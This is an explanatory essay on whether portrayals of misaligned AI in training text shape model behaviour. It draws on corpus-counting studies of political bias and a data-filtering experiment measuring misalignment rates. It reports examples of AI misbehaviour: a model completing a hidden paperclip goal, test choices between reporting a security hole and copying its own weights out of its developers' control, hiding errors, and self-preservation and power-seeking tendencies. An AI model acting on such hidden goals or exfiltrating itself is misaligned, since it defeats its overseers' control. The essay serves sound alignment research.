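# What counts of AI portrayals in training text can show about a model's dispositions

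## The argument that models act as AI is portrayed in their training text

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training text about misbehaving AI systems makes a language model more likely to misbehave. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents. A model is misaligned if it pursues ends its developers or users did not want, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Corpora contain many portrayals of misaligned AI, from film scripts to technical papers in which safety researchers work out how an AI might escape control. If a model learns from this writing how an AI acts, then counts of hostile and friendly portrayals should give some evidence of the model's disposition,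 meaning its tendency to act in a certain way across many situations.

The step from a tally to a disposition needs four premises:

1. Training corpora hold more negative than positive portrayals of AI.
2. Models reproduce patterns roughly as often as they met them in training.
3. A model whose prompt casts it as an AI draws on text about AIs.
4. Later training does not overwrite what the model learned from that text.

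Someone can believe that hostile portrayals do some harm without holding all four. A forecast from a count needs every one of them.

### Turner's essay

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025), an essay by Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner argued that if developers train a powerful model to predict, for example, a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, the model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He proposed building a dataset to measure existing models, then comparing remedies on a small scale, then running a large trial at an industry laboratory, with each step depending on positive signals from the one before. The remedies were to leave such text out of training, add favourable text, or label stories as good or bad so that the model learns to tell them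 apart.

Turner is not asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI, though his argument is easy to misread that way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked in the comments for a disclaimer. Turner at first considered that "too much defensive writing", but then added one under the heading "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". In it he wrote that he did not want AI pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make no real difference among the trillions of other tokens (words or fragments of words) in a corpus. He conceded in the same thread that public discussion would have a downside if the effect were strong and developers did nothing about it.

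Other commenters objected that a capable model would work out deception for itself, whatever its developers removed. Turner replied that his concern was the model's tendency to deceive, which training on sentences describing AIs as deceptive could strengthen even if the model already knew what deception was. He noted that training a model on more mathematics than code does not hide code from it.

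In Transformer's news article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He is suspicious because observed misbehaviour closely matches what people had already predicted online. The article also gives two other possible explanations for the match, that the writers predicted correctly or that researchers look only for the behaviour they expect.

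### From text to conduct

Developers train a model in stages of very different sizes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining then used 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, including some multiple-choice questions. Some versions then went through continued pretraining on one billion more tokens, half from new synthetic documents (texts that other models wrote for the experiment) and half repeated from the midtraining material.

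At this point the developers have a base model, which continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Tice and colleagues trained theirs on about four billion tokens of example conversations, less than one percent of the amount used in earlier training, and then on 270,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Large developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding or mathematics problems and training strengthens the strategies that succeed.

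Predicting text often requires modelling characters. To predict the next line of a story about two rivals for a job, for example, a model needs some representation of what each rival wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining as the stage at which a model becomes able to simulate a huge range of such characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional machines. On this account, post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. The researchers are unsure how complete the account is. A model might, for instance, have goals that belong to no persona.

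Tice and colleagues define a related quantity, the alignment prior, which is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when it acts as a particular persona. Suppose a prompt casts a base model as an AI assistant and offers it a choice between confessing an error and hiding it. If the model hides the error in 30 of 100 trials, that 30% is one estimate of its prior for the assistant persona. The same model might hide the error in 5 of 100 trials when cast as a nurse.

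The last mechanism in the argument is out-of-context learning, in which a model learns statements during training and later applies them when the prompt doesn't repeat them. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports the standard demonstration. A model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin speaking German. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. It also did so when the prompt named only the company that, according to other training sentences, makes Pangolin, which required a two-step inference. The ability seemed to improve with model size. This widens the range of text that could matter, since a plain statement in an essay that advanced AIs will deceive their overseers might shape a model's conduct just as a story would.

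### How well the premises stand

Both camps have mostly relied on impressions to judge whether negative portrayals of AI outnumber positive ones. Tice and colleagues raise the possibility with an "if". Marks and colleagues name the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as bad role models. On the other side, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a reply to critics of the group's own scenario about a hostile AI, says that thousands of stories about good AIs already exist alongside thousands about bad ones. None of the three gives a count. The result would also depend on which texts were included, since a count of science fiction alone could easily give the opposite answer to one that included every news item about a helpful chatbot.

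The idea that models reproduce patterns at their training frequency has a firmer basis, because the pretraining objective rewards it. For each token the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. Say that a certain opening sentence about a robot leads to a betrayal in 70% of the documents that contain it (an invented figure). A model that puts probability *p* on betrayal pays on average

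−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest at *p* = 0.7. So frequency matching is what training aims at. The frequency in question, though, is the one that holds after that particular opening. It is not the share of betrayals in the corpus as a whole, and a user's request for help with a spreadsheet looks very little like the opening of a robot story.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that a model cast as an AI draws on text about AIs. As an example, Marks and colleagues began a response for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model continue. It filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock goal of rogue machines in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal. The example is good evidence that the model can produce this stock character, but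 poor evidence of how often it does so unprompted, because the opening words strongly suggested a villain.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examines the same premise through training data. Influence functions estimate how much a given output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. The paper applies them to answers in which an early assistant model appeared to play a misaligned AI. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves in a lifelike way, often with a desire to preserve itself. One result, which Bronson Schoen raised in a comment on Turner's essay, fits the premise less well. For an answer about wanting to stay functional, the top passage was a script with HAL 9000 in it, but the second was about an exhausted man facing a snake.

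Counts of AI portrayals leave out human characters, which may also shape how a model acts. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggested that a dialogue system can pick up an instinct for survival from the many human characters in its training set. Assistants do borrow from people. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model, set to run a vending business, that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. If the assistant persona comes partly from human characters, the ratio of bad machines to good ones covers only part of the relevant text.

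The sharpest dispute is over how much later training changes the tendencies a model picks up in pretraining. Tice and colleagues cite research by Ji and colleagues which found that models resist further training and drift back towards those tendencies. But the AI Futures Project argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment. Its main example is Claude, which behaves much more like the helpful assistant its developers trained than like the Terminator, and which seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, an interest that most internet text doesn't reflect. The group also expected training on hard problems to grow from between 1% and 10% of computing effort to about half by 2026, though it admits that it knows of no formal argument for equating a share of computing with a share of a model's values. It thinks training on hard problems could produce power-seeking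 even without fiction about AI, because seeking power is useful for succeeding at tasks.

Claude's usual manners are fair evidence of how it behaves in ordinary conversations, which post-training mostly covers. A reader replying to the group objected that in situations very unlike those in post-training, a model may fall back on the characters it learned earlier. Safety researchers worry most about those situations.

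### Four things a count might need to measure

Much of this disagreement is about which property of the text matters. The simplest candidate is raw frequency, the number or share of documents with a given portrayal. Turner relies on it when he says that self-censorship would make a negligible difference among trillions of tokens, and so does the AI Futures Project when it calls its scenario "a drop in the ocean".

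Salience is how strongly a piece of text stands out through directness, density or repetition, apart from how much of it there is. A thousand documents that directly state what one named model does are more salient than a thousand novels in which a sinister robot briefly appears. The AI Futures Project accepts that self-fulfilling effects can occur when the text is extremely salient, but it also uses the word to cover documents that researchers add after pretraining. This combines salience with position in training, the stage at which the model is trained on the text. The two should be considered separately, since an experimenter who adds a dense batch of documents at the very end changes both at once.

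A text's influence may also depend on how far the model treats it as being about itself, which can differ between a story about some robot and a report about the model in training, even if the two are equally long and vivid. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if its scenario proved eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in that story, in which case the scenario would matter more than its small share of the training text suggests. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of phrases in open corpora, found a first-person formula of AI assistants 0.28 times per billion tokens in one pretraining corpus and 2,664 times per billion in a post-training mixture, so text in the assistant's own voice is concentrated in the part of training that a count of web documents leaves out. How far a model identifies with a text can also change while the corpus stays the same. *Alignment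 midtraining for animals* (2026) relays a point from the researcher Evan Hubinger that the prior may be far more negative once models class themselves as superhuman AIs.

One formula holds all four candidates:

predicted tendency = (sum of weight × direction) ÷ (sum of weights)

Each document gets a direction (1 if it portrays AI negatively, 0 if positively) and a weight for how much it affects the model. Raw counting sets every weight to 1. The other three candidates are reasons to give some documents more weight.

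In an invented example, a corpus holds 800 negative and 100 positive web documents, and the developers add 50 positive documents late in training. By raw count, the negative share is 800 ÷ 950, or 84%. If each late document instead has a weight of 40, the late documents contribute 50 × 40 = 2,000, the total weight is 800 + 100 + 2,000 = 2,900, and the negative share falls to 800 ÷ 2,900, or 28%. The forecast negative share is exactly one half when each late document has a weight of 14. The corpus alone is not enough to determine whether the true weight is 1, 14 or 40, and anyone who can choose the weights afterwards can make the formula fit nearly any result.

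The formula also simplifies by assuming that influences add up and that every document has a clear direction. Turner's essay, for example, describes AIs with bad goals to help prevent them, so it is hard to say whether to score it 0 or 1 in a tally.

A count is an observation of a corpus as it exists, so even if models trained on corpora that portray AI more negatively behaved worse, a confounder (some further factor that shapes both the text and the behaviour) might be responsible. To test whether the text affects behaviour, researchers can intervene on the corpus. They train two models in the same way except for the text in question, and attribute the difference in behaviour to that text, allowing for chance variation between training runs. Tice and colleagues did this by removing some text about AI and adding other text, and each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end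 AI chip. Counting phrases in a corpus takes far less computing, which is a large part of its appeal.

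## Counting political leanings in training text and in models

Researchers have already tried this kind of inference on politics, where leanings are easier to define than an AI's hostility. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) counted left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the training data of OLMo 2 and compared the counts with the models' answers to questions about policy. OLMo 2 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their full training data. A revised version of the paper adds two other families, Pythia and Falcon 2. The researchers altered no text and trained no new model, so their findings are observational.

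### The documents and the classifier

OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, Dolma, is 22.4 terabytes, its midtraining corpus, Dolmino, is 5.14 terabytes, and its post-training sets are about 1.4 gigabytes each. Ceron and colleagues drew random samples, left out code and non-English text, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label each document left, right or neutral. The neutral label covered both documents with no political content and political documents with no clear lean.

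| Dataset | Stage | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 (4.2%) | 4,644 (1.5%) | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Midtraining | 200,000 | 10,537 (5.2%) | 3,374 (1.6%) | 3.1 |
| Example conversations | Post-training | 193,447 | 2,863 (1.5%) | 242 (0.12%) | 11.8 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training | 313,609 | 5,792 (1.8%) | 920 (0.29%) | 6.3 |

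Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by a factor of roughly 3 to 12, though the lowest ratio falls to 2.3 if Pythia and Falcon 2 are included. Sampling error is a minor concern, since samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents from Dolma gave nearly the same shares. Classifier errors are a bigger concern.

To validate the classifier, Ceron and colleagues used 4,434 articles from 110 American news outlets. Two students with a political science background had rated each article from very left to very right, and a third person settled their disagreements. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.71. F1 combines precision (the share of documents given a label that were labeled correctly) with recall (the share of documents belonging under a label that received it), and macro-F1 averages it over the three labels. The classifier scored 0.72 and 0.73 on two sets of speeches from the US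 Congress, and 0.82 on 171 documents from the pretraining data. Those 171 documents were all left-leaning or right-leaning, so the last test could not measure how often the classifier assigns a political leaning to a document that has none.

The classifier marked 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, so its false positives have a left-to-right ratio of 2.6, close to the ratio it found in Dolma. More than nine in ten documents in these corpora are neutral, so even a small error rate on them can produce more false positives than there are political documents. If the classifier misread ordinary web pages three-tenths as often as neutral news articles, a corpus with no political documents would appear to be 4.2% left-leaning and about 1.7% right-leaning, almost exactly Dolma's figures.

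That extreme case is certainly false. The Guardian and HuffPost are the largest sources of the left-leaning documents, and the researchers found clusters of documents arguing about gun control and climate change. False alarms at this ratio also can't produce the ratio of 11.8 in the example conversations. Still, the true ratio in Dolma could be some way above or below 2.8, and the validation figures aren't enough to work out how far.

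### From counts to a correlation

The left-to-right ratios play no direct part in the paper's main result. For that, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state, restrictive migration policy, and law and order. They took the documents already marked left or right and had another Llama model judge whether each one supported or opposed each policy. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

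(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents),

so 300 documents for a policy and 100 against it give a stance of 0.5. The number would be the same for 3 documents and 1. It is a balance, like the ratio of hostile to friendly AI portrayals, and it carries no information about how much text there is.

This second classifier was weaker, with a macro-F1 that averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.83 on migration to 0.53 on law and order. The task was also hard for the two human annotators who labelled 200 documents. Their Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) averaged 0.59, but was only 0.39 on liberal economic policy.

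To measure the models' leanings, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as that a country should introduce an hourly minimum wage. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, combined each wording with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees in 1,620 answers and disagrees in 540 scores 0.5. When averaging the scores on one issue, the researchers gave more weight to statements the model answered more consistently, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.68 instead of 0.5.

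Each model and each dataset then had eight numbers, one per issue, and the researchers correlated the two lists. The correlation coefficient *r* is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Across the pairs of OLMo 2 models and datasets, *r* averaged 0.90, ranging from 0.88 for Dolma and the base model to 0.93 for the preference data and the model trained on it. In the revised version, which covers all three families, *r* ranges from 0.63 to 0.93, and the result for Pythia is not statistically significant.

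Each of these correlations appears to use only eight data points. With so few, *r* has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 0.90 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.98. Even that range assumes that the eight issues are independent, which they aren't, since people who favour a larger welfare state also tend to favour environmental protection.

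### What a match across issues can and can't show

OLMo 2 leans towards four of the policies (a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society) and against three (liberal economic policy, restrictive migration and restrictive financial policy), and is neutral on law and order. A corpus with the same overall leaning will correlate strongly with the model even if their leanings don't match in any finer detail.

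An invented example shows how a shared political lean can produce a high correlation. Suppose a corpus scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 on the four favoured issues, and the model scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 on them in the same order. On the three opposed issues, the corpus scores −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3 and the model scores −0.3, −0.4 and −0.6. Both score zero on law and order. The model ranks the issues within each group in exactly the reverse order of the corpus, yet the correlation is 0.87. So the published figure may reflect little more than the fact that the text and the models both lean left, in which case the eight issues amount to one observation.

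A high *r* also doesn't show how strong the model's leanings are. If each of the model's scores were 0.3 higher than the corpus's, the correlation would still be 1. Someone forecasting how often a model will misbehave needs to know the level, which a correlation across issues doesn't provide.

The similarity of the corpora is an even bigger problem. In the revised version, the corpora's stances correlate with each other at 0.97 to 0.99. If a model correlates at 0.90 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.98 with another, the model must correlate at about 0.80 or more with the other corpus too, though it never trained on it. Ceron and colleagues suggest that the corpora are so alike because developers mostly start from the same crawl of the public web and differ in how they filter it. They offer this as a reason why models from different families share a political profile. They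 may well be right, but it also means there is hardly any variation between corpora that could account for differences between models.

The classifier is also a language model trained on web text, and it may interpret ambiguous documents in line with its own leanings. If OLMo 2 has similar leanings, part of the apparent match between corpus and model would be a match between the two models. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but an average score of 0.65 is low enough that it could easily allow it.

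### The causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. The arrow of interest here runs from the corpus to the base model. The base model and post-training each have an arrow to the finished assistant's answers. The developer has arrows to both the corpus and post-training, because the same company picks the web pages, filters, example conversations and people who rate answers. The date also has arrows to both, because developers working in the same year use much the same web and methods.

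The diagram therefore has two routes between corpus and answers. One goes forward through the base model and is the effect the hypothesis is about. The other goes back from the corpus to the developer or the date, then forward through post-training. Because the developer and the date are confounders, a correlation combines both routes unless researchers compare models with the same developer and date.

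OLMo 2's base model, which has had no post-training, already matches Dolma at 0.88, so its political profile must come from the text it trained on. Ceron and colleagues conclude that political bias is encoded during pretraining, which is plausible for OLMo 2. However, their data can't identify which feature of the text is responsible. In Dolmino, the right-leaning documents come almost entirely from blogs, while the left-leaning ones include many from major newspapers and Wikipedia. Counting left- and right-leaning documents is therefore partly counting edited and unedited prose, and a model might learn more from one kind of prose than the other, whatever its politics. The researchers rightly call their results correlations and not causal mechanisms, although they also describe them as "compelling evidence" that political viewpoints in the data strongly shape the model's behaviour.

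Evidence from other models suggests that post-training plays a larger part in political leanings. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave base and post-trained versions of seven models invented disputes between two countries, such as a jet shot down after it crossed a border, and made them choose which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was neutral on China as a base model and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 after post-training. Post-training moved all three Western laboratories' models against China and three of the four Chinese laboratories' models towards it.

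Base models answer multiple-choice questions badly, so this result doesn't cleanly refute the view that the corpus sets the leaning. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test may miss a bias that a base model has. Ceron and colleagues make the same point about their own base models, which lean the same way as the later versions but give less consistent answers. They couldn't tell whether post-training strengthened OLMo 2's views or only made its answers reflect them more reliably.

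*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) supports a position between the two. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the next generation of the OLMo family, what the paper calls deep bias stayed near its pretrained level throughout later training. But the total share of biased results rose from 35.8% after training on example conversations to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. If AI portrayals work the same way, a count of web documents might explain a minimum level of a behaviour but miss a good part of what users see.

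### The same diagram with AI portrayals

For portrayals of AI, the date is probably the worst confounder. People have written far more about AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a corpus collected in 2026 very likely holds more text about AI, both hostile and friendly, than one collected in 2020. Over the same years, post-training has come to include much more reinforcement learning on hard problems. The AI Futures Project suspects that this training produces power-seeking by itself.

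In a hypothetical set of four models, two date from 2023 and two from 2026. Hostile AI portrayals make up 1.0% and 1.4% of the 2023 models' corpora, and both models pick the misaligned option on 10% of test questions. For the 2026 models, the shares are 3.0% and 3.4%, and both pick it on 30%. Across all four, the correlation between share and misbehaviour is 0.98, but within each year the model with the larger share misbehaves no more often. Any change between 2023 and 2026, including in post-training, could explain the correlation.

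The bias could also go the other way. Developers who worry about misbehaviour may train harder against it as their models improve, and newer models would then behave better despite being trained on more text about rogue machines. A flat or negative correlation would therefore not rule out that such text makes models behave worse.

Classifier error would probably be a bigger problem too, because AI portrayals are rarer than political text. Suppose 0.5% of documents portray an AI as hostile, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag 0.4% of the corpus correctly and about 1% wrongly, so around seven in ten flagged documents would be mistakes. Even a 1% error rate would make this count nearly useless unless someone checked a large sample of the flagged documents by hand.

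Even a perfect count would give only one ratio per corpus, whereas the political study covered eight issues. Researchers could get more data points by counting portrayals of each behaviour separately, such as deception, resistance to shutdown, and seeking power, then checking whether the behaviours a corpus portrays most are the ones the model shows most. These behaviours would cluster too, since a story about a rogue AI usually contains all three.

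### When a count deserves more weight

Earlier studies also compared counts with model behaviour. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, an open corpus, and tested models trained on it. When given two worked examples, GPT-J was 77.6 percentage points more accurate at multiplication for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. They did not claim that frequency caused the gap, which could have other explanations. Round numbers, for instance, are common in text and also easy to multiply. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects without retraining a model. They drew a causal diagram and compared cases that matched on the confounders in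 it. They estimated that BERT, an early language model, was about 18.5 percentage points more likely to give an answer because it appeared most often alongside the subject. Their method assumes that the diagram leaves out no confounder, and they call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of such studies.

Later researchers have leaned towards changing the training data to test its effects. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a general recipe for retraining models on altered data. For *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), researchers trained small models on invented text in which the evidence for an answer depended on the era. This raised a score designed to detect such dependence from 0.229 to 0.351. They then also looked for predictors of the same score in real training data from an earlier OLMo model. The strongest predictor they found was how rarely an answer appeared, which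 accounted for about 2% of the variation.

Even when nobody can retrain the model, some counts are better evidence than others. The first requirement is that the training corpus is public. Elazar and colleagues could not analyse the released version of RoBERTa, another early model, because its training data was not available, so they trained their own copy on data they had. The training data for most leading commercial models is also unavailable, so a count of some other web corpus is a guess about what the model was trained on.

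Exposure also has to vary while other things stay the same. Ideally, the models would be pretrained on corpora that portray AI in substantially different ways, and everything after pretraining would follow the same recipe. Training several copies of each model from different random starting points would help show how much models differ by chance. Elazar and colleagues had 25 copies of BERT for this purpose, and their estimates varied by only about a point. The corpora of OLMo 2, Pythia and Falcon 2 are so alike that exposure differs little between these models.

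A dose-response prediction states in advance how behaviour should change as exposure grows, and if it holds, coincidence is a less likely explanation. The political study allows a rough check of this kind. The ratio of left to right rises from 2.8 in Dolma to 11.8 in the example conversations, but after training on those conversations, OLMo 2's positions are in the same direction as before and only somewhat stronger. If the raw ratio in the latest text drove the model's views, one might expect a bigger change, though there are so few conversations compared with Dolma that the comparison is not decisive.

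The prediction is more useful when it describes a distinctive pattern that a confounder would be unlikely to produce. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) gives a good example, though from an experiment. One linguistic theory holds that speakers avoid an unusual phrasing because they keep hearing the conventional one. If so, adding examples of the conventional phrasing should have a larger effect than adding examples of the unusual one. When the researchers tripled each in turn in the training data of GPT-2, a small early model, the effects were +0.73 and −0.29, whereas simple sensitivity to frequency predicts effects of equal size. The four candidates for what matters in AI portrayals could likewise imply different effects from the same change in the text.

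The strongest observational test would be to predict the behaviour of models that played no part in choosing the method. Researchers would use some models to decide how much weight to give each kind of document, fix those weights, and then predict how other models will behave before testing them. This would prevent them from choosing weights to fit the results. The count adds nothing unless its predictions are also more accurate than assuming that a new model will act like the average of existing ones. That baseline would be hard to beat because models' political leanings are so similar.

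Ceron and colleagues propose that future work remove heavily political text before pretraining to reduce the model's leaning. This would also test whether that text contributes to the leaning. Removing the text while keeping the developer, the date and the post-training the same would close the back route in the diagram, which recounting the existing text cannot do.

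## Removing text about AI from a training corpus

Tice and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after removing most of the documents that mentioned AI. They told both models that they were AIs and had them choose how to act in thousands of difficult situations. Finding the documents to remove also gave the researchers a rough count of the text about AI.

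### The test

The researchers measured each model's misalignment rate, the share of 4,174 questions on which it picks the misaligned one of two actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, and each describes a single situation. In one, an AI finds a security hole that would let it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a server outside its developers' control, and it can either report the hole or use it. The misaligned action is meant to be tempting because it would help an AI pursue almost any goal.

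Of these questions, 2,671 come from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about a hostile AI. The other 1,503 come from the ten chapters of a textbook on AI safety. In other experiments, the researchers added synthetic documents based on the article questions and held out the textbook questions to test whether the effects carried over to situations those documents didn't cover. The filtered model saw no synthetic documents, so comparing its results on the two sets only shows whether they depend on where the questions came from.

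Each model answered every question in eight formats, using four layouts, each with the two options in both orders. The order matters because small models often favour whichever option comes first. A model that always answered A would score exactly 50% over the two orders, so 50% is the score of a model whose answers don't depend on the content of the options.

To check the questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So a capable model can easily tell which option is misaligned. Still, choosing some of the misaligned options is only weak evidence of bad intent. In one question, an AI that summarises the activity of other AIs notices purchases of chemicals that could be combined into something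 dangerous. Its list of harms doesn't cover such purchases, and the misaligned answer is to leave them unflagged to spare human reviewers a false alarm. A model could choose that answer by taking its instructions literally.

### What the blocklist caught

Tice and colleagues found the AI text with a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories. Any one of 221 terms was enough to remove a document. These include the names of fictional rogue machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, of AI safety organisations, and of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as general vocabulary such as "LLM" and "transformer" (the design behind most language models). The other 464 terms removed a document only in pairs, when it contained both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and one of 336 other words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

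The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. To design it, the researchers labelled 529 documents by hand. In 230 of these, an AI was misaligned or some other non-human intelligence was in conflict with humans. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% is partly a result of the limit they set.

The researchers openly chose recall over precision, accepting many false positives to miss as little as possible. The software ignored capitalization and searched the whole document, so the two words in a pair could be pages apart and unrelated. The list of negative nouns includes "goals", so a school newsletter with one item on the robot club and another on the football team's goals would probably be removed. "LLM" can also mean a law degree, and "transformer" can mean a piece of electrical equipment.

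The documents the blocklist flagged confirm this. They mostly cover science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government topics. The 20 most common triggers are mostly technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The paper prints three flagged passages. One is a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Another is the start of an article that praises AI for diagnosing cancer and then warns developers against six types of AI. The last is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course, in which a speaker says that humans would be in endless conflict with any equally intelligent, human-like species. None of the passages describes an AI system misbehaving. GPT-5.1 had also selected all three for removal in a separate analysis, so they are unlikely to be the blocklist's worst mistakes.

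More precise filters exist. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an earlier study of removing text relevant to biological weapons, used a blocklist of about 6,000 terms and then passed documents containing two or more of them to a machine-learning classifier. Tice and colleagues used that project's pretraining for their unfiltered model but did not add a classifier to their own filter. A classifier could have sorted the flagged documents into hostile, friendly and neither.

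### The missing ratio

If the blocklist catches nearly every hostile portrayal, hostile portrayals make up at most about 9.3% of the corpus. The share would be 4.7% if half the flagged documents portray a misbehaving AI, and under 0.5% if one in twenty does. The paper gives no estimate of the blocklist's precision that would narrow this range.

The figure is an even poorer guide to friendly portrayals, because the filter removes some and keeps others. It would remove an enthusiastic article about a new OpenAI product, since the company's name alone is enough, but would keep a children's story about a kind robot if the story contained none of the 336 other words.

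The total share of documents that a filter flags is a poor guide to how a corpus portrays AI. In one hypothetical corpus, 0.9% of documents portray AI as hostile, 0.3% portray it as friendly, and another 8.1% match the filter for other reasons. In a second, the shares are 0.5%, 1.5% and 7.3%. A filter that caught all of these documents would flag 9.3% of each corpus, even though the ratio of hostile to friendly portrayals is three to one in the first and one to three in the second.

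The hand-labelled set can't supply the ratio either. Hostile portrayals make up 43% of it (230 of 529), but the researchers drew it mainly from web documents containing science-fiction terms, posts on the forum LessWrong, and a collection of writing on AI safety. Dangerous AI is a common subject in all three. The researchers mention, without giving a number, that examples of well-behaved AIs were rare in the set, which is to be expected in a sample chosen this way.

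As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a ratio of negative to positive AI portrayals for any training corpus. *Who Put the I in AI?* comes closest among counts of actual training data, but it counts fixed phrases, such as an assistant's denial that it is conscious. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) uses 530,445 newspaper articles that mention AI or related terms, along with Twitter posts, to study how people discuss the technology. Newspapers and tweets are only part of a model's training data, and their mix of portrayals may differ a lot from that of fiction, forums or company websites.

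A first estimate wouldn't take much work. Tice and colleagues have released their filtered corpora, so another team could compare them with the original data to recover the flagged documents, then label a random sample by hand. If 5% of 2,000 sampled documents were hostile, the margin of error on that share would be about one percentage point. Estimating how many friendly portrayals the filter missed would require a separate sample.

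### The effect on behaviour

Before post-training, removing the text lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. The table gives the exact figures and the rates after both models went through identical post-training.

| Stage and prompt | Article questions, unfiltered | Article questions, filtered | Textbook questions, unfiltered | Textbook questions, filtered |
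|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training, told it is an AI | 44.7% | 30.9% | 39.6% | 21.7% |
| After post-training, given no role | 34.9% | 30.8% | 29.2% | 24.6% |
| After post-training, told it is an AI assistant | 41.0% | 31.4% | 38.8% | 25.7% |
| After post-training, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | 33.5% | 27.7% | 31.3% | 23.1% |

A correlation between existing models could not support the same conclusion, because the developer or the date might explain it. Here the researchers chose which corpus each model got, so neither factor could influence the choice, and they gave both models the same design, amount of training and post-training. Like random assignment in a drug trial, this removes the need to list and measure every confounder, which Elazar and colleagues had to do for their estimates. Any remaining difference between the models reflects the change in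 corpus, plus chance.

After post-training, telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant, rather than giving it no role, raised its misalignment rate by 6 points on the article questions and 10 on the textbook questions. The same sentence changed the filtered model's rate by about 1 point on each set. This is what one would expect if models cast as AIs draw on text about AIs, since the unfiltered model had read a lot about how AIs behave and the filtered model had read little.

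The effect is also smaller after post-training. On the article questions, the gap between the models shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the prompt, mainly because the unfiltered model improved. The filtered model hardly changed on those questions unless the prompt also told it to be honest and harmless, and it did slightly worse on the textbook questions than before. The researchers think their post-training data was a poor match for the test because its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests rather than about AIs deceiving people or seeking power.

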